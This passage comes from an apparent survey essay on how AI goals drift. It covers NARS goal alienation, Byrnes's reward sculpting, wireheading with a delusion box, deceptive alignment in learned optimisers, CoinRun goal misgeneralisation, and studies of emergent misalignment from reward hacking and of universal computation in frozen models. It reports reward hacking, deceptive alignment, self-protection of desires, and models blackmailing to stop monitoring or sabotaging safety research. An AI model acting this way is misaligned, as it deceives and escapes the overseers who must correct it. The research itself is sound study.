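Wang calls what happens to the delivery agent "goal alienation". The system adopts a goal as a means to a parent goal, but the derived goal later becomes an end in itself, and pursuing it may do nothing for the parent goal or even prevent the system from achieving it. Wang gives several reasons why NARS does not tie derived goals permanently to their parents. Remembering every derivation and consulting it whenever a goal comes up would take too much time and memory. A derived goal may also serve other goals, or become useful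 again later. And a system with insufficient knowledge cannot conclude that a goal has lost its value just because its parent is no longer active.

Wang took the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) opposed theories that traced every adult motive to a few inborn drives. Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, so any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". In his examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for it after becoming a wealthy banker, and a good workman cannot do a careless job even when high standards cost him money.

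Some of Allport's evidence comes from experiments on rats. In one, rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. In another, rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often performed it when full.

Allport also argued that only an unfinished skill or interest can become a motive. This was his answer to the objection that, if skills can turn into motives, walking and speaking should be among the strongest, since people practise them so much. A child learning to walk does so for its own sake, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Scholarship and art continue to motivate people because nobody completes them.

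Wang generalises functional autonomy to all intelligent systems, but his explanation differs from Allport's, which relies on the tension of unfinished tasks. In NARS, a goal persists because the system has stored a number for it and has no routine that withdraws that number. A perfected skill would therefore persist as a goal as easily as an unfinished one. The human and animal cases show that means can turn into ends, but they are only indirect evidence of how often this would happen in a machine or how long it would last.

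### Why Wang puts education first

In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) holds designers and users responsible for the goals they enter, but says that these goals do not dominate a system's broader effect on society. In his exchange with Muehlhauser, he concludes that a friendly AI would be mainly the result of "proper education, not proper design", because two systems with the same design and initial goals can develop very different goals from different experiences. He therefore thinks designers should control what a system experiences, especially early on, much as parents do, and that they will learn how mostly by working with "baby AGIs". He does not think this can guarantee safety, because nobody can control all of a system's experience, and even a well-educated system may do harm out of ignorance in a new situation.

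The 2012 paper applies the same approach to the drives that Omohundro predicted. Wang agrees that systems will very likely derive goals such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Most people have some goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs, but their other goals keep these in check. He would therefore try to keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming.

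The delivery agent is a difficult case for this view. It learned from experience that short routes had stopped working, but this did not change its stored goal. An anti-goal would have changed the outcome even if the same things had happened on the roads. How well education works therefore depends on the rules designers build in for how beliefs affect goals.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser replies with the argument for goal preservation, which holds that an advanced system will adapt its instrumental goals (his term for derived ones) but has reason to keep its final goals.

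This reply assumes that the system treats final and derived goals differently. The agents in the proofs do, because they score every future with the same utility function u. NARS has no equivalent function. It measures desirability against D, which summarises its current goals, and after the first year these include keeping routes short. If NARS considered whether to preserve its goals, it would have the same kind of reason to preserve the goal of short routes as to preserve customer satisfaction. The argument for goal preservation would then also apply to goals produced by drift.

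A defender of Muehlhauser's view could say that a capable system would record which goals are final. A label takes up very little memory, and NARS already stores something similar. It attaches a list of source inputs to each truth-value and desire-value to avoid counting evidence twice. Hahm and colleagues also mention that it keeps a limited record of a derived goal's origins. But the list has a maximum length, so a goal derived through a long chain of inferences may no longer have an entry for the original goal.

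Even a complete record would not be enough, because the delivery agent could know that it once derived the goal of short routes from customer satisfaction and still not have worked out whether short routes serve it now. Muehlhauser's reply works for a system that keeps the record, checks its derived goals against it and gives the original goal priority when they conflict, but having a final goal does not by itself make a system do these things.

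Muehlhauser and Wang also define intelligence differently. Muehlhauser defines it as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, so an agent that forgot which goals its derived goals were meant to serve would be less intelligent by his definition. Wang defines it as how well a system adapts with what it has, and forgetting old derivations may be part of adapting.

### Whether a system could keep its derived goals in line

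One strict remedy, which Wang considers in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, is to let a system derive only goals that it can prove consistent with its original ones. He thinks such a system would have no intelligence, like a conventional computer that does only what its users literally ask.

If the proof must show that a goal will really help, he is right almost by definition, because a system with insufficient knowledge cannot prove that any plan will work in the outside world. In its first year, the delivery agent could not have proved that short routes would keep satisfying customers, so it could not have adopted short routes as a goal.

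A weaker kind of proof is available. The Gödel machine has to prove only that a change raises expected utility, given its axioms about the environment, which can include probabilities. An agent under a similar rule could adopt short routes as the best choice on present evidence. It would miss good plans whose value it could not prove in time, but it could still learn and plan.

Designers can also do without proof. In *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems*, Michael Cox and colleagues include checking whether a goal is still useful among the things a system can do with its goals. For short routes, the delivery agent could do this with a single deduction from a belief it already has, which gives the expectation of 0.45. It could not check thousands of goals every evening, but it could check the few that decide the next day's routes. Wang's argument from limited resources counts against checking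 every goal, but much less against checking those that are about to determine an action.

He could object that a derived goal may be worth keeping because it serves other goals, even if it no longer serves the goal it came from. The agent could allow for this by adding up all its current reasons for taking short routes, including saving fuel. Its beliefs might still be wrong or outdated, so some goals would outlast their usefulness, though for less time than if it never checked.

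Wang also thinks that a ban on goal alienation would remove much that people admire in intelligent beings. People enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served, and many of the most successful scientists and artists love the work itself. These examples show that alienated goals can be valuable to the people who have them, but not that intelligence requires such goals. A delivery company also has little reason to want an agent that drives short routes for their own sake.

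## The view that a fixed reward gives rise to learned desires

A derived goal in NARS can outlast its usefulness because no routine withdraws it. A reinforcement learner has such a routine. Its designers fix a reward function, and a learning rule keeps adjusting the system's values to the rewards it receives. According to the third view, these learned values are what the system wants, and the reward function only shaped them.

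In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies this view to a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn in roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. It would have an actor-critic design, in which an "actor" proposes actions and a "critic" rates them with a value function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the reward function by far the most important place for programmers to intervene in such a system. The desires the system learns may still differ from the reward function.

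### Two learning algorithms

In Byrnes's account, two algorithms run all the time. One learns about the world from sensory input and looks for good plans, and the other updates desires from the reward function. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief without changing their desires. If they try a new activity and enjoy it, they gain a desire to do it again, which they may lose if it stops being pleasant.

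By this division, an agent's values have changed only if the second algorithm has changed something. Byrnes takes that algorithm to be temporal-difference learning or something similar:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is the general form of the earlier rule, which was for tasks that give a reward only at the end. The reward r arrives between situation s and the next situation s′, and γ discounts the value of s′. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected.

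Suppose the delivery company opens a new depot, which the agent starts by valuing at 0. Each day the vans leave from the depot, the customers are satisfied, a reward of 1 arrives and the day ends. Nothing of value comes afterwards, so V(s′) is 0. With α = 0.5, the value of the depot changes as follows:

Day 1: 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5

Day 2: 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75

Day 3: 0.75 + 0.5(1 − 0.75) = 0.875

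The error halves each day, so the value approaches 1. If the reward then stops because customers have moved away, the outcome depends on whether the agent is still learning.

| After day | Reward and learning both continue | Reward stops after day 3, learning continues | Learning stops after day 3, then the reward stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.438 | 0.875 |
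| 5 | 0.969 | 0.219 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.109 | 0.875 |

An agent that is still learning loses its desire for the depot within days. If learning has stopped, the agent keeps preferring this depot to one it values at 0.6, no matter how long the reward is absent.

The same rule spreads value backwards to whatever usually comes before a reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent sorts parcels for the depot each morning, which brings no reward in itself. The value of sorting is still 0 after the first day, because the depot had no value yet when the agent sorted. It rises to 0.225 on the second day and 0.45 on the third. The agent now values sorting, which began only as a means. The value function stores one number for sorting and no record of where that number came from, so, like NARS, it doesn't distinguish final goals from derived ones.

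NARS gives up a goal less easily than a temporal-difference learner does. In NARS, a hundred good days with short routes outweighed three hundred mostly bad ones. A temporal-difference learner with α = 0.5 would lose most of the value it had learned to place on short routes after a few failures. The delivery agent's drift in the evening district could therefore last only if its learning were very slow, had stopped, or did not update the relevant estimate.

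Some estimates may go uncorrected even when learning is switched on. The rule updates values only for situations the agent encounters, so an agent that always picks the depot it values most may never discover that another has become better. According to Byrnes, a learned prediction can also trigger the very reaction it predicts, so nothing corrects it. This is Byrnes's explanation for what the writer Scott Alexander calls trapped priors, such as a fear of spiders that survives thousands of harmless encounters. The same would happen to the delivery agent if its reward were a grade it gave its own day and it always gave the grade it expected. The update would then be 0.875 + 0.5(0.875 − 0.875), which leaves the value at 0.875.

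A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that desires depend so heavily on built-in rewards. The commenter argues that people learn much of their morality from culture and then train their own feelings to match it. Utilitarianism, for instance, began as an unfamiliar chain of reasoning, yet some people now feel its conclusions viscerally. If learning about the world can reshape desires, an agent's values could change through reading and argument without any new reward from outside. Byrnes's two algorithms might still be separate pieces of code, but the output of one would feed into the other.

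### Fitting the reward too closely

Continued learning brings desires closer to the reward function. Byrnes warns against too much of this, which he calls "over-sculpting", because a reward function nearly always has errors, and an agent whose desires fit it closely will exploit them. In his example, an AI rewarded for positive feedback from people kidnaps their families to force them to give it.

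The delivery agent receives a point for each customer who reports being satisfied. Suppose 80% of customers report this after good service, but all of them do when the agent withholds their parcel until they press "satisfied". With enough experience of both, the agent will value good service at about 0.8 points per customer and withholding parcels at about 1. It will have learned the reward function correctly, but it will favor withholding parcels over the good service the company wanted.

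The agent may also learn the exploit before the intended desire. Byrnes expects a learner to pick up "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because other people's annoyance depends more directly on whether the learner gets caught.

The extreme case is wireheading, or taking control of the reward signal itself. Ring and Orseau analyse it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using a delusion box, an imaginary device that sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent gives it. An agent that seeks reward can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

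Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.8 from honest work reaches this point when it is about 83% sure that the box exists, while one that averages 0.5 needs to be only 67% sure.

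Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of ideal agent would also use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would show itself the ones that count as success, and an agent that tries to predict its inputs would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. They present these results as arguments, not strict theorems. They also note that a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box, since the machine's proofs guard against rewrites that lower expected reward, and seizing the reward signal raises it.

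Their reward-seeking agent predicts future reward and maximises it directly. An agent of Byrnes's kind acts on learned values, so it may know that tampering would bring a high reward and still have little desire to tamper. Suppose the delivery agent values honest work at 0.8 and tampering at 0, with α at 0.5. If it tampers once and receives a reward of 1, the value of tampering rises to 0.5, still below the value of honest work. After three attempts, the value of tampering would be 0.875, higher than that of honest work. Whether the agent starts wireheading therefore depends on how often it tries options that look inferior, and on whether anyone stops it first.

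An AGI might also protect its desires on purpose, by avoiding experiences that would change them or by editing its own learning rates. Byrnes calls such avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example that he has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. Omohundro and Bostrom make the same argument about goals written by designers, but here the agent protects desires it has learned. As with a written goal, this protection helps the designers only if the desires are good.

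### Settling on something that only accompanied reward

Byrnes uses "under-sculpting" for the opposite failure, in which desires stop changing before they match what the designers intended. The agent then keeps wanting something that was only correlated with reward in training. What it ends up wanting may depend on the order of its experiences, or even on the random numbers used to start its training. This makes the result hard to predict, whereas designers of a pure reward-maximiser can at least inspect the reward function and ask what would score highly.

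Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) present a more radical version of the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In Byrnes's AGI, programmers write the code that searches for good plans. Hubinger and colleagues consider the possibility that training produces a neural network that does this search itself, because searching is a good way to do the task. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who made it did the searching for a good design.

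If training produces an optimiser, there are two objectives. The base objective is the one the training procedure uses to select the network, such as expected reward. The mesa-objective is the one the network uses to select actions ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta"). Nobody writes down the mesa-objective; training settles on whatever objective produces good performance. Once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective.

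Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors. They also use humans as an example. Evolution selected human brains for spreading genes, but people pursue their own goals and may decide not to have children.

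A learned optimiser could also work out the base objective and score well on it only to further its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Good behaviour in training would then be no evidence of a good objective. Their paper was theoretical, and they said that the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to show experimentally that trained agents can stay capable in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random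 places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

The agents had enough training, but it lacked experience that separated the coin from the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes the standard agent as learning from 100,000 generated levels. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information and pursued the coin correctly.

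Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments closely resembles goal alienation. Agents earned a reward for opening chests but not for collecting keys, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key in sight was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

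The CoinRun agent's critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference across 950 images. It gave the highest value to the spot just left of the end wall, where the coin had been in training. With a permeable wall, the agent ran straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had therefore learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

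This complicates the idea that a system's desires lie in its value function. In Byrnes's design, the critic's ratings determine which plans the agent carries out. In these agents, the critic trained the actor, but the actor chose each move without using the critic's ratings. Anyone predicting the agents' behaviour at the wall from their learned values would have been wrong.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a test for whether an agent has an effective goal. A test is needed because any behaviour is optimal under some made-up utility function. Theirs compares how probable the behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing one of a set of simple goals with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location counted as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. A policy that had memorised one route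 and moved randomly elsewhere scored 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger settings. The test also does not show that an agent searches internally for good plans, and they state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers.

### When training changes a language model's aims

A language model's weights hold its knowledge, skills and tendencies together, with no separate store of desires, so training it on one thing may change others. In 2025 and 2026, several groups found that narrow training can make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to the training task, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

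For a *Nature* article, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained existing models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o, on examples of insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the retrained GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

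That experiment trained models on examples, without reward. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating on the task, comes closer to Byrnes's over-sculpting. In a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. The instructions hinted at ways to do this, such as ending the program before the tests ran or supplying the expected answers without solving the problem.

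Training lasted only 24 steps of four problems each. Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

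Another group of models received the same training with one sentence added to the instructions: "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that did not cheat. Both groups had the same reward function and earned reward for the same behaviour, so the difference in what they learned beyond the task came from how the instructions framed the cheating. This is strong evidence that a fixed reward function does not by itself determine what a system comes to pursue.

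Jose and Stastny also tried to supply this framing before the reward training, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this opinion in debates. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure, while theirs scored 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had already raised misalignment somewhat before the reward training, mainly in the monitoring scenario.

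Documents that created a new association had the intended effect. When they described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat began to reason that way about ethics. Jose and Stastny suggest that the original training had already linked cheating to bad behaviour in general, and that their documents were too weak to break that link. They tested one model in one training environment, so other models may respond differently.

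In one case, narrow training also seems to have strengthened something that the model had already learned from its original data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small group of directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to a kind of character. Blocking these directions throughout the narrow training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the same activity to an untouched model produced broad misalignment without any training. The depot's value, by contrast, started at 0 and grew only because reward followed.

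Training data other than cheating and insecure code can also trigger misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on a finding that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions makes models more inclined to malice, and reports that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. A small amount of bad data may be enough. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that models learned reward hacking when just 1% of their training examples contained it. Later reinforcement learning amplified the habit and spread it beyond the original task.

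Researchers disagree about how regularly this happens. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, four models from two families learned to cheat consistently, but misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. Unlike Jose and Stastny, they found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable.

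Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment from narrow examples but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and training methods, but cites evidence that its measured size changes when different judges score the same answers. Its benchmark therefore compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, across eight kinds of misbehaviour. There is good evidence that the effect exists, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will occur or how large it will be.

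### Models that keep learning after release

In all these experiments, researchers trained a model and then tested it. The risk would be more persistent in a model whose weights kept changing while people used it. Providers usually update their models only every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), but *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent's weights on its own experience in deployment, while users see an ordinary chat service.

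A delivery agent that learned this way would never reach the last column of the depot table, where a useless desire lasts because learning has stopped. But it would risk learning from every mistake in the reward. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that online reinforcement learning adapted to changed facts better than the other methods it compared, but was sensitive to noisy reward signals. If, for a week, a software fault recorded customers as satisfied when their parcels arrived late, the agent might come to favour late delivery.

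There is little direct evidence about how continuing updates affect goals. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, studied the more basic question of how far a model's internal representations move as it learns one task after another. Representations of general mathematics inputs moved by 26% when training changed only an added memory table, and by 64% or 97% when it changed add-on weights, depending on how those weights were organised. With the memory table, nearly all the movement came during the first of seven tasks, while with the add-on weights it kept accumulating.

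Larger changes in how a model represented a task's inputs also went with more forgetting of that task. Wu did not measure goals, and a model's representations can change a great deal while its goals stay the same. Still, if a designer relies on training a model to behave well before release, later updates may alter the weights that behaviour depends on. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) treats alignment as something developers must maintain through every update, both for this reason and because people's ideas of good behaviour change.

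### Whether learners come to have a fixed goal

If desires keep changing with experience, the agents in the proofs about goal preservation may be a poor model of what training produces. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this possibility in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). Much writing on AI safety assumes that an AGI will have a "wrapper", an outermost process that serves one unchanging goal and decides how to use all the system's other abilities. The blogger agrees that an agent with a wrapper will protect its goal, but argues that this does not explain why a learning process would create one.

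People are nostalgebraist's main counterexample to the idea that a highly capable agent needs a wrapper, meaning a fixed goal that the rest of its mind serves. They can reason about means and ends in every area of life, but their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper. Whether an AGI would have one matters for safety because nostalgebraist thinks agents with wrappers are inevitably hard to align, while an AGI without one might have moral doubts and be open to persuasion.

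One reply is that agents with unstable goals tend to stabilise themselves. A delivery agent might value satisfied customers at weekends and short routes on weekdays. Every Sunday it books evening deliveries for the coming week, and every Monday it pays a fee to cancel them. The agent would do better by either goal if the switching stopped, so it always has a reason to make its current goal permanent, even if it has had no lasting goal before. It might also settle on a fixed compromise, since the fees set back both goals.

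A later commenter on nostalgebraist's essay calls this pull towards a fixed goal "absolutely tiny, if at all present". The commenter objects that the argument would apply equally to people, who are not automatically strategic. The commenter also objects to predicting an AI system's behavior without considering its training data, which has mattered enormously for every system built so far.

The reply holds only if the agent meets several conditions. The delivery agent must notice that its goals alternate, foresee the harm this will do and have some way to stop it. The CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic with different aims, and nothing in it could have detected the mismatch. The agent must also care now about what happens later. A desire to report today's deliveries honestly gives it little reason to control what it will want next year, but a desire for the company to have satisfied customers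 in ten years gives it a strong one.

Byrnes takes a position between the two. He expects AGIs to resist changes to their desires by default, since an AGI needs desires about the future to be effective. Similarly, someone years into a campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. But an agent can also have desires that may lead it to accept or even seek change, as people do when they hope to grow wiser. Byrnes thinks an AGI needs both desires about outcomes and a concern for virtues such as honesty. His 2026 notes list a related worry that, over a long time, the desires about outcomes might crowd out the concern for virtues.

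Even an agent with a strong tendency to keep its goals stable would not return to the designers' goal, because it would preserve whatever it valued at the time. For example, a CoinRun agent that became able to protect its goal after training would protect the goal of running to the right.

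## Whether unchangeable code limits what a system can become

A Gödel machine changes itself by rewriting its own program. A designer could rule out such changes by storing the program in read-only memory, which the running system cannot alter. Some systems would then keep the methods they started with, whatever they learned, but a system whose program reads part of its data as instructions could still acquire new ones.

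### How a fixed program can change its method

An interpreter is a program that reads instructions from memory and carries them out. Every web browser contains one. The browser's own code stays the same while it runs scripts that its makers have never seen.

In the 1930s Alan Turing described the extreme case of a system with unchangeable code. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is written on their tape.

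If a system's code amounts to a universal machine and its memory is large enough, then for every method a computer can carry out, some data would make the system carry it out. If the system can also write to the part of its memory that holds this data, it can switch methods as it runs without any change to its code. Only a limit on the data could then rule out a method.

A very small program can show the effect. The delivery company could run its planner on a loop that nobody can edit. Every evening the loop goes through a table from top to bottom and does what each row directs. At launch the table has two rows:

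Row 1: If fewer than half of today's customers were satisfied, write "Order the stops by when people are home" in row 2.

Row 2: Order the stops by distance from the depot.

| Evening | Customers satisfied that day | Row 2 when the loop reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Order the stops by distance from the depot |
| 2 | 30% | Order the stops by when people are home |
| 3 | 75% | Order the stops by when people are home |

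On the second evening the agent began to plan in a different way, and no line of the loop changed.

Someone could object that row 1 contained the new method from the start, so anyone who read the table at launch could have foreseen it. Everitt and colleagues would not call this self-modification either, since a single fixed rule still leads from the agent's history to its actions. But suppose row 1 told the agent to copy the district manager's latest message into row 2. The new method would then come from a message that nobody had written at launch. Row 1 could also tell the agent to overwrite row 1, which would change how the agent changes its methods. A fixed rule exists in these versions too, but knowing it tells the company little about what the vans will do next month. (For a universal machine, no general procedure can work out from the code and data what the machine will eventually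 do.)

This loop is far from universal. If its code supports only two ways of ordering stops, no entry in the table will add a third or make the agent send an email. Many programs are limited like this. A satnav treats its map as distances to add up, and a Q-learning program updates its ratings of actions but never the rule it uses to update them. A designer can therefore restrict a system's methods by fixing its code, as long as the code never treats data as instructions.

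Even in ordinary software, it is difficult to guarantee that unchangeable code will limit what a program can do. When designers stopped processors from running code stored in data areas, attackers began to write lists of addresses there instead. These addresses make a program run fragments of its own approved code in an order the attacker chooses.

### Language models as general-purpose computers

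A language model has no such barrier, because its instructions and its other data arrive as one stretch of text. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. A model that has a bounded window and always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. The window therefore limits what the model can compute, since there are computations that no finite automaton can perform.

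Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed this limit by giving a frozen model an external memory. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. The memory stores pieces of text under names, and the name "op" always holds the next instruction. A short fixed program repeats the same cycle:

1. Fetch the text stored under "op" and fill in any stored values that it mentions.
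2. Send the result to the model.
3. Search the model's reply for new values and store them.
4. Stop if "op" now contains "halt", and otherwise start again.

This is the delivery company's loop with a language model carrying out the rows. Schuurmans used it to simulate a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, and wrote one prompt for each state. For example, when the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it must leave the 0, move right and go to state B. The prompt for state A contains this rule and the one for reading a 1. The model's reply stores a 0 in the current cell, adds one to the head's position, and puts the prompt for state B into "op".

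Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 possible situations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 prompts can reach the model. Schuurmans tried all 29, with the model set to always choose its most probable next token, and every reply was correct. If every step is correct, so is a computation of any length. Schuurmans also kept the surrounding program too simple to be universal by itself, so that program alone could not account for the system's universality.

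The result proves that a real model with frozen weights, Flan-U-PaLM, can run any algorithm, given unlimited memory and the right prompts. Finding those prompts took effort. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour "brittle" and reports that the approach did not work with every model. Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow "if-then-else" instructions, so the prompts use only "if-then" instructions.

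An external memory is not strictly necessary for computational universality. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used a long string of symbols instead. The model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, reads a few symbols at the front of the string. A program adds the model's output to the far end, moves the reading position along by one and repeats, so the model later reads what it wrote. Logicians have known since the 1960s that systems of this kind can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues constructed one with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, and found a single system prompt that led the model to apply every rule correctly.

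Their decoding procedure differs from that of an ordinary chat, where each new token directly follows the text the model has just read. It must also let the model produce two symbols at some steps. If every step used up one symbol and added one, the string could never grow, and the system could perform only computations that fit in memory proportional to the length of its input.

Both of these studies tested existing models. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general theorem about a network designed for the purpose. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models. For every computable function, there is a prompt that makes this one network compute the function on every input. The prompt is a program written with seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell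 holds a 0, and jump if it holds a 1. The network runs the program by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, from which it can reconstruct the state of the computation at any point.

The prompt cannot be a list of answers, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. If a computation takes a Turing machine t steps, it takes the network at most a number of steps roughly proportional to t log t, so the network's running time grows at most slightly faster than the Turing machine's. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens), and a chain of thought with no maximum length. The numbers inside the network must also become more precise as the computation gets longer.

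### What the universality results leave open

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many such proofs do not describe any model that a company could deploy. A deployed model has one context window size and one level of numerical precision. A proof that needs more precision for longer inputs, as Qiu and colleagues' does, is in effect about a family of models. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) avoids the growing precision and shows that one network can compute any computable function if the prompt describes a suitable Turing machine. The network still needs a context window that lengthens with the memory the computation requires.

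Cui and colleagues argue that what a single fixed model can compute depends heavily on the program that decides what the model reads when the text no longer fits in its context window.

| What the program does with text that does not fit | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | Only what fits in a fixed amount of memory |
| Adds each new token to the end and moves the window along | What fits in memory proportional to the input |
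| Lets the model call a tool that runs programs | Anything computable, given enough memory |

The last row holds for any model, because the tool is already universal. Coding agents that write and run Python are an example, so the interpreter argument doesn't depend on a theorem about transformers in their case.

The first row is less restrictive than it looks. A window of 4,096 tokens, filled from a vocabulary of 50,000, can hold about 10^19,247 different texts. A system with that many possible inputs is not universal, but it has ample room to change its methods, as the delivery company's table did with two rows. The dispute over universality therefore affects the claim that a fixed model can come to use any method at all, but not the claim that it can change its method.

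These results show that some data could produce a particular change, but not that ordinary use would. Schuurmans had to search for the right wording even to get a simple conditional to work. The theorems also concern which outputs follow from which inputs, not what a system pursues. A delivery agent's notes on when people are home are very unlikely to contain a working program for something else by accident. But a person can write instructions into the data on purpose, and training can produce a network that works out new methods as it runs.

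### Learning with fixed weights

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained recurrent networks to do this. These networks pass some of their internal activity, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives its latest observation, its last action, the reward for that action, and a signal if an episode has just ended. It keeps its hidden state across several episodes of one randomly chosen task, and the state resets before a new task begins.

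An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many such tasks to increase the total reward per task. The networks that score best quickly identify what kind of task they are in and then use that information. After training, Duan and colleagues keep the weights fixed, so any further learning happens in the hidden state.

One test used a row of levers, each of which gives one point with an unknown probability. A good player has to try several levers before settling on one. The Gittins index is a strategy that mathematicians designed for such problems. The figures below are average total rewards over 1,000 problems.

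| Problem | Random choice | Gittins index | Network with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
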